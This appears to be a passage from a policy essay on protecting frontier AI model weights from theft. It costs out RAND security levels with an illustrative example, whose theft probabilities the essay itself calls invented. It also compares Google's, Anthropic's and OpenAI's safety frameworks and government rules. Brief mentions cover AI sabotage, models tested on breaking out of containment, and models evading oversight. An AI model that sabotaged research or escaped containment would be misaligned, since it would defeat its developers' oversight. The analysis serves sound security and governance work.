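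Limiting the strongest measures to a short period makes sense only if the developer can identify the months when a theft would do the most harm. Otherwise, running SL5 for six months instead of a year costs about half as much and prevents about half as much theft, so the break-even probability stays the same. If buildings add a large one-off cost, shortening the period raises the break-even probability.

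If the boost fades, the best candidate for buying the strongest measures is the period before an equally good open model is released. That period was about four months in 2026, but automated research could stretch it to years. A developer that had planned to stay at SL5 only briefly would then have to either extend it or leave the model exposed while it was still far ahead. A temporary SL5 therefore needs an end condition as well as a trigger, and the release of a comparable open model would be a better end condition than a fixed date.

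## What have developers chosen, and why not more?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that names the capabilities at which they would strengthen security. None of these policies commits its company to SL5 for any model, even temporarily. We can check the reasons the companies give for their choices against the money example.

### Google weighs security against innovation

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further precautions. It recommends a minimum RAND level for each. Two of the capability levels concern AI research.

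Google recommends SL3 for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It accepts that a thief could use such a model to develop much more powerful ones. But it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. It sees this as a reason against any security level with "substantial innovation costs".

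Google recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same total cost. It accepts slower innovation in this case because a thief with enough computing power might soon have far more powerful models that perhaps nobody could defend against.

The money example broadly supports both recommendations. SL4 lowers the yearly probability of theft by 18 percentage points for $6 billion, so it pays if the average theft would cost at least $33 billion. A model that speeds up research without automating it probably can't start runaway compounding, and without that risk the average loss is $56 billion. SL3 is then the better choice if the weights alone would give the thief less than about 60% of the benefit behind that loss, which is plausible. With full automation and a 5% chance of runaway compounding, the average loss is $305 billion, and SL3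 is better only if the weights alone would provide less than 11% of the benefit. Google's argument about workflows would be weak in that case, and Google doesn't use it there.

Google makes a similar trade-off for models that could help with severe cyberattacks. It recommends "SL2+", a level it added to RAND's scale that extends SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. States might want to steal such a model too, but Google expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks higher security is probably not worth the cost.

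Google adds that its recommendations would have limited social value unless the whole field adopts SL4. A thief who fails at one company can try another, but in the money example SL4 costs $6 billion and removes $54.9 billion of expected loss. It would therefore benefit the public even if 89% of the thieves it stopped stole an equally good model elsewhere. The condition makes more sense as a way to protect Google's competitive position than as a claim about social value.

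### Anthropic's recommendation and its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
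- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is automating research, and the trend points to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubled progress would make it 81-fold. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

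In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This suits its aim of detecting the start of runaway compounding, but it makes the doubling test a poor guide to what a thief would gain. Suppose research got harder, and progress would have halved if AI had not kept it steady. That would not count as a doubling, but a thief facing the same difficulty could double its pace with the stolen model. In the money example, a sustained boost like this can justify SL4 even if runaway compounding is impossible. Such a model might meet the replacement test, but only once it could do all the research.

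Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also wants each developer to make a strong argument that theft would not make even teams backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that met the first recommendation would struggle to meet the second if a state made stealing the weights a top priority, because RAND designed SL4 to stop only top-tier states' standard operations.

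Anthropic would relax the requirement for security against rivals that accept a credible safety regime, because developers would not need to protect their model weights from them. An agreement with a rival state could therefore replace some of this security if developers trusted the agreement.

Anthropic commits itself to less than SL4. It will carry out the "moonshot" security projects already mentioned, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats, including threats from its own staff. It will publish reports on the risks, with outside review. It says it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

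Anthropic's policy first separated plans from recommendations in version 3.0, from February 2026. Under the previous policy, which ended with version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

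In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the company's existing security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from models that could automate simpler research was sabotage by the AI, rather than theft. Its newer recommendation for fully automated research is much stricter about insiders: developers should be able to stop even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe.

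### OpenAI's rule to stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires security controls including layered defences, restricted access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI bases these controls on general security standards and doesn't assign them a RAND level, so it is hard to tell which attackers they are meant to stop.

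"Critical" means fully automated AI research. The early sign is a superhuman research agent. The late sign is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer that waited for the late sign would act only after its lead, and therefore the value of its weights, had grown considerably.

At the Critical capability level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is a stricter written commitment than any from Google or Anthropic, but how strict it is in practice depends on what OpenAI decides is adequate. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

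OpenAI has since faced this question for cybersecurity, where the framework has the same rule. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach a Critical threshold. In the weeks before, it had paused part of its training and delayed its largest run, but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. So the rule led to a partial slowdown of weeks, which might be long enough to add monitoring and isolate some machines, but SL5 needs years of preparation. If a model reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement before OpenAI had prepared, the company would have to choose between a very long halt and a lower standard.

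OpenAI partly anticipates this in its framework, which calls for significant progress on the necessary security investments by the time a model reaches High, so that they are in place at Critical. The $3 billion example supports early preparation for the same reason, although OpenAI's main worry is people losing control of AI rather than someone stealing it.

OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, but the rewritten framework doesn't seem to be public. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and cuts whole computing clusters off from the internet. It also has its strongest models try to break out.

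Barriers meant to contain models also close some routes for a thief. They don't amount to SL5, which also covers staff, buildings and supply chains, but a developer that has already accepted part of the slowdown for containment should count only the rest of it toward the cost of SL5. In the earlier example, SL5 costs $12 billion for equipment and staff and $48 billion in slower research. If containment already imposed three-quarters of that slowdown, SL5 would cost an extra $24 billion. It would then just pay for itself even with only a 5% chance of runaway compounding, since the break-even cost in that case is $24.4 billion.

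OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these stronger security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a developer with no spare chips could run those models about a sixth less. The effect on research would probably be smaller, because some research doesn't depend on running models. OpenAI gives no figure for that effect.

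### Rules that depend on rivals

The companies set different thresholds and name different kinds of protection.

| Company | Capability in AI research | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Progress substantially faster than before | SL3 |
| Google | Can automate any of its AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| Anthropic | Can replace all its researchers, or progress doubles | Roughly SL4 for the industry; security research and monitoring for itself |
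| OpenAI | Like an engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's own list of controls |
| OpenAI | Superhuman researcher, or progress five times faster | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |

All three also leave room to do less if their rivals do less. Google will accept a security level below its own recommendation if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

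One good reason for such exceptions is that protecting a model prevents little harm if thieves can easily get an equivalent one. But the exceptions can also keep every company's security low. If two companies were at SL3 and both followed Google's rule, each could call SL3 adequate because the other was also at SL3. OpenAI's condition is better in this respect, because if each company had to keep its standards above the other's, the two could not keep lowering them in turn.

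Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses its research threshold, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. In that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

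The first promise applies when delay does a company the least harm, because a company with a long lead can lose some of it and still be ahead. In a close race, only the second could apply, and a single competitor that failed to meet the standard would cancel it. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

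### The company's share of the loss

Much of the harm from a theft falls on people other than the developer, so a company that bears a tenth of the harm would stay at SL3 in the money example. The next table compares the totals for all three levels in billions of dollars a year, assuming a 5% chance of runaway compounding.

| Level | Total cost if all harm counts | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
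| SL3 | 91.5 | 9.2 |
| SL4 | 42.6 | 9.7 |
| SL5 | 78.2 | 67.2 |

The company saves about half a billion dollars by staying at SL3, although SL4 would reduce everyone's combined costs by more than half.

A company would choose the higher level of protection for its own benefit only if it bore enough of the harm from a theft, and how much is enough depends on the chance of runaway compounding.

| Chance of runaway compounding | Share of harm needed for SL4 | Share of harm needed for SL5 |
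|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18% | Not worth buying at any share |
| 5% | 11% | Not worth buying at any share |
| 13.9% | 4% | 100% |
| 25% | 3% | 58% |

A company would therefore choose SL4 even if it bore only a modest share of the harm from a theft. It would choose SL5 only if runaway compounding were quite likely and it bore most of the harm.

Assuming that a company bears a fixed share of losses also overstates what it would lose in the worst outcomes, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion bears half of any loss until it has nothing left. It would lose $10 billion from a fading boost, $100 billion from a sustained one and its whole value from runaway compounding. With a 5% chance of runaway compounding, its average loss would be $77.5 billion. It would buy SL4, which would save it about $14 billion a year for $6 billion. It would not buy SL5, which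 would save it only another $6 billion for $60 billion.

This company would lose everything whether runaway compounding cost the world $5 trillion or $34 trillion, so the higher figure wouldn't change its calculation. From the public's point of view, SL5 would be worth buying once runaway compounding was about 2% likely, but the company would not buy it until the chance reached about 73%. The company's interests therefore differ most from the public's in the catastrophes that make up most of the case for SL5.

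These companies' leaders may care about more than finances. They would suffer in a global catastrophe too, and Google and Anthropic discuss harm to society at length. These sums measure the financial pressure on a company. Its leaders can resist that pressure, although shareholders and competitors may make this difficult.

### Why nobody wants to go first

A company also counts some costs that are not losses to the public. If stronger security slows its research, some customers will move to a rival. The company loses revenue, but the rival gains it and the customers still get a similar product.

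Suppose half of SL5's $48 billion slowdown cost is business that goes to rivals. The cost to the public is then $36 billion rather than $60 billion, and the break-even probability of runaway compounding falls from 13.9% to about 8%. A company that moves to SL5 alone still pays $60 billion. If all its rivals move too, none loses business to the others, and each pays $36 billion.

In the example, SL5 prevents about $104 billion of harm a year if the chance of runaway compounding is 25%. A company that bears more than 58% of the harm would buy SL5 even if its rivals didn't. One that bears between 35% and 58% would buy it only if its rivals did too. If every company were in that range, none would buy SL5 before the others, though all would prefer a common rule requiring SL5 to the present situation.

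The conditional recommendations from Google and Anthropic are what we would expect from companies in that position, though they concern SL4 rather than SL5. However, a company that bears less than 35% of the harm could publish the same recommendation. It would not want SL5 even if every rival adopted it, but it could support the idea without spending anything as long as the condition seemed unlikely to be met.

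A company shows its sincerity better by working to bring the condition about. Anthropic promises to argue for its recommendations through industry groups and public policy, and would like outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments. OpenAI has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Neither company's proposals commit it to a particular level of weight security if others agree.

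### Sharing the cost

Shared standards, subsidies and joint research all make strong security cheaper for each company. SL4 would need very little help, since a subsidy of just over half a billion dollars a year would persuade the company that bears a tenth of the harm to adopt it.

SL5 is much harder. The next table keeps the 25% chance of runaway compounding and adds one form of help at a time. The company still bears a tenth of the harm, so SL5 saves it $10.4 billion a year.

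| Help, added in turn | Company's yearly cost of SL5 |
|---|---|
| None | $60 billion |
| All rivals adopt SL5 too | $36 billion |
| Government pays for equipment and staff | $24 billion |
| Joint research halves the remaining slowdown | $12 billion |

Even with all three kinds of help, the company would be slightly better off without SL5, although the public would gain about $80 billion a year. The help makes SL5 cheaper but doesn't make the company responsible for more of the harm. To close the gap, a government would have to require SL5, pay part of the remaining slowdown cost, or make companies liable for more of the damage. Liability would work less well for the largest losses, because no company could pay them.

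Joint research might do more than the table suggests, since each company can copy what another has learned. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's precaution that greatly reduces risk, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. So a government that paid one developer to find a less disruptive way of isolating weights might improve security at several companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation, The Straits Times reported in April 2026 (*US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). This cooperation is easy because sharing a warning doesn't require a company to slow its development, and all three lose business to cheap copies of their models. They could also share information about attempts to steal weights, although a company might hesitate to tell competitors how an intruder got in.

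A purely American arrangement would not end the race with foreign developers. Anthropic therefore wants countries to align their rules, including the evidence they require, so that developers in one country don't gain from weaker rules.

### What governments require and ask for

Some rules cover the protection of weights, but they seem to let developers decide how much protection is enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes the document for California as a record of how it manages catastrophic risks, and says the EU code requires "adequate cybersecurity protection".

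To meet both, it lists measures including encryption, multifactor authentication, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, staff screening and outside testing. It doesn't name a RAND level or a class of attacker. If OpenAI reads the rules correctly, a developer could satisfy them without trying to stop a state.

Coverage of unreleased models is also uneven. OpenAI's list protects unreleased weights, but its risk assessments under this framework apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases that involve evading oversight. A research-automating model kept internal could therefore receive less scrutiny under these procedures than a weaker released model. Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

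Congress has focused mostly on copying by distillation. Despite its name, the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is about companies that query American models to imitate them. According to The Straits Times, the draft bill would make offenders candidates for sanctions and encourages a government-backed centre for sharing information about such attacks. A joint report on Chinese AI models, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, also recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Its findings concern open Chinese models and the capabilities their makers extracted from American ones.

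At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the security of their model weights (Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at the weights, and for details of the companies' defences. He argued that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead at a click, and that a country's security had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. The companies had not replied when Reuters published the article.

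Full answers would be useful, because every probability of theft in the money example is invented. But a count of attempts could mislead, because a company with good monitoring will detect more attacks than a careless one, so the safest developer might report the most. Khanna could learn more by also asking how each company discovered the attempts, how far the intruders got and how long they had been inside.
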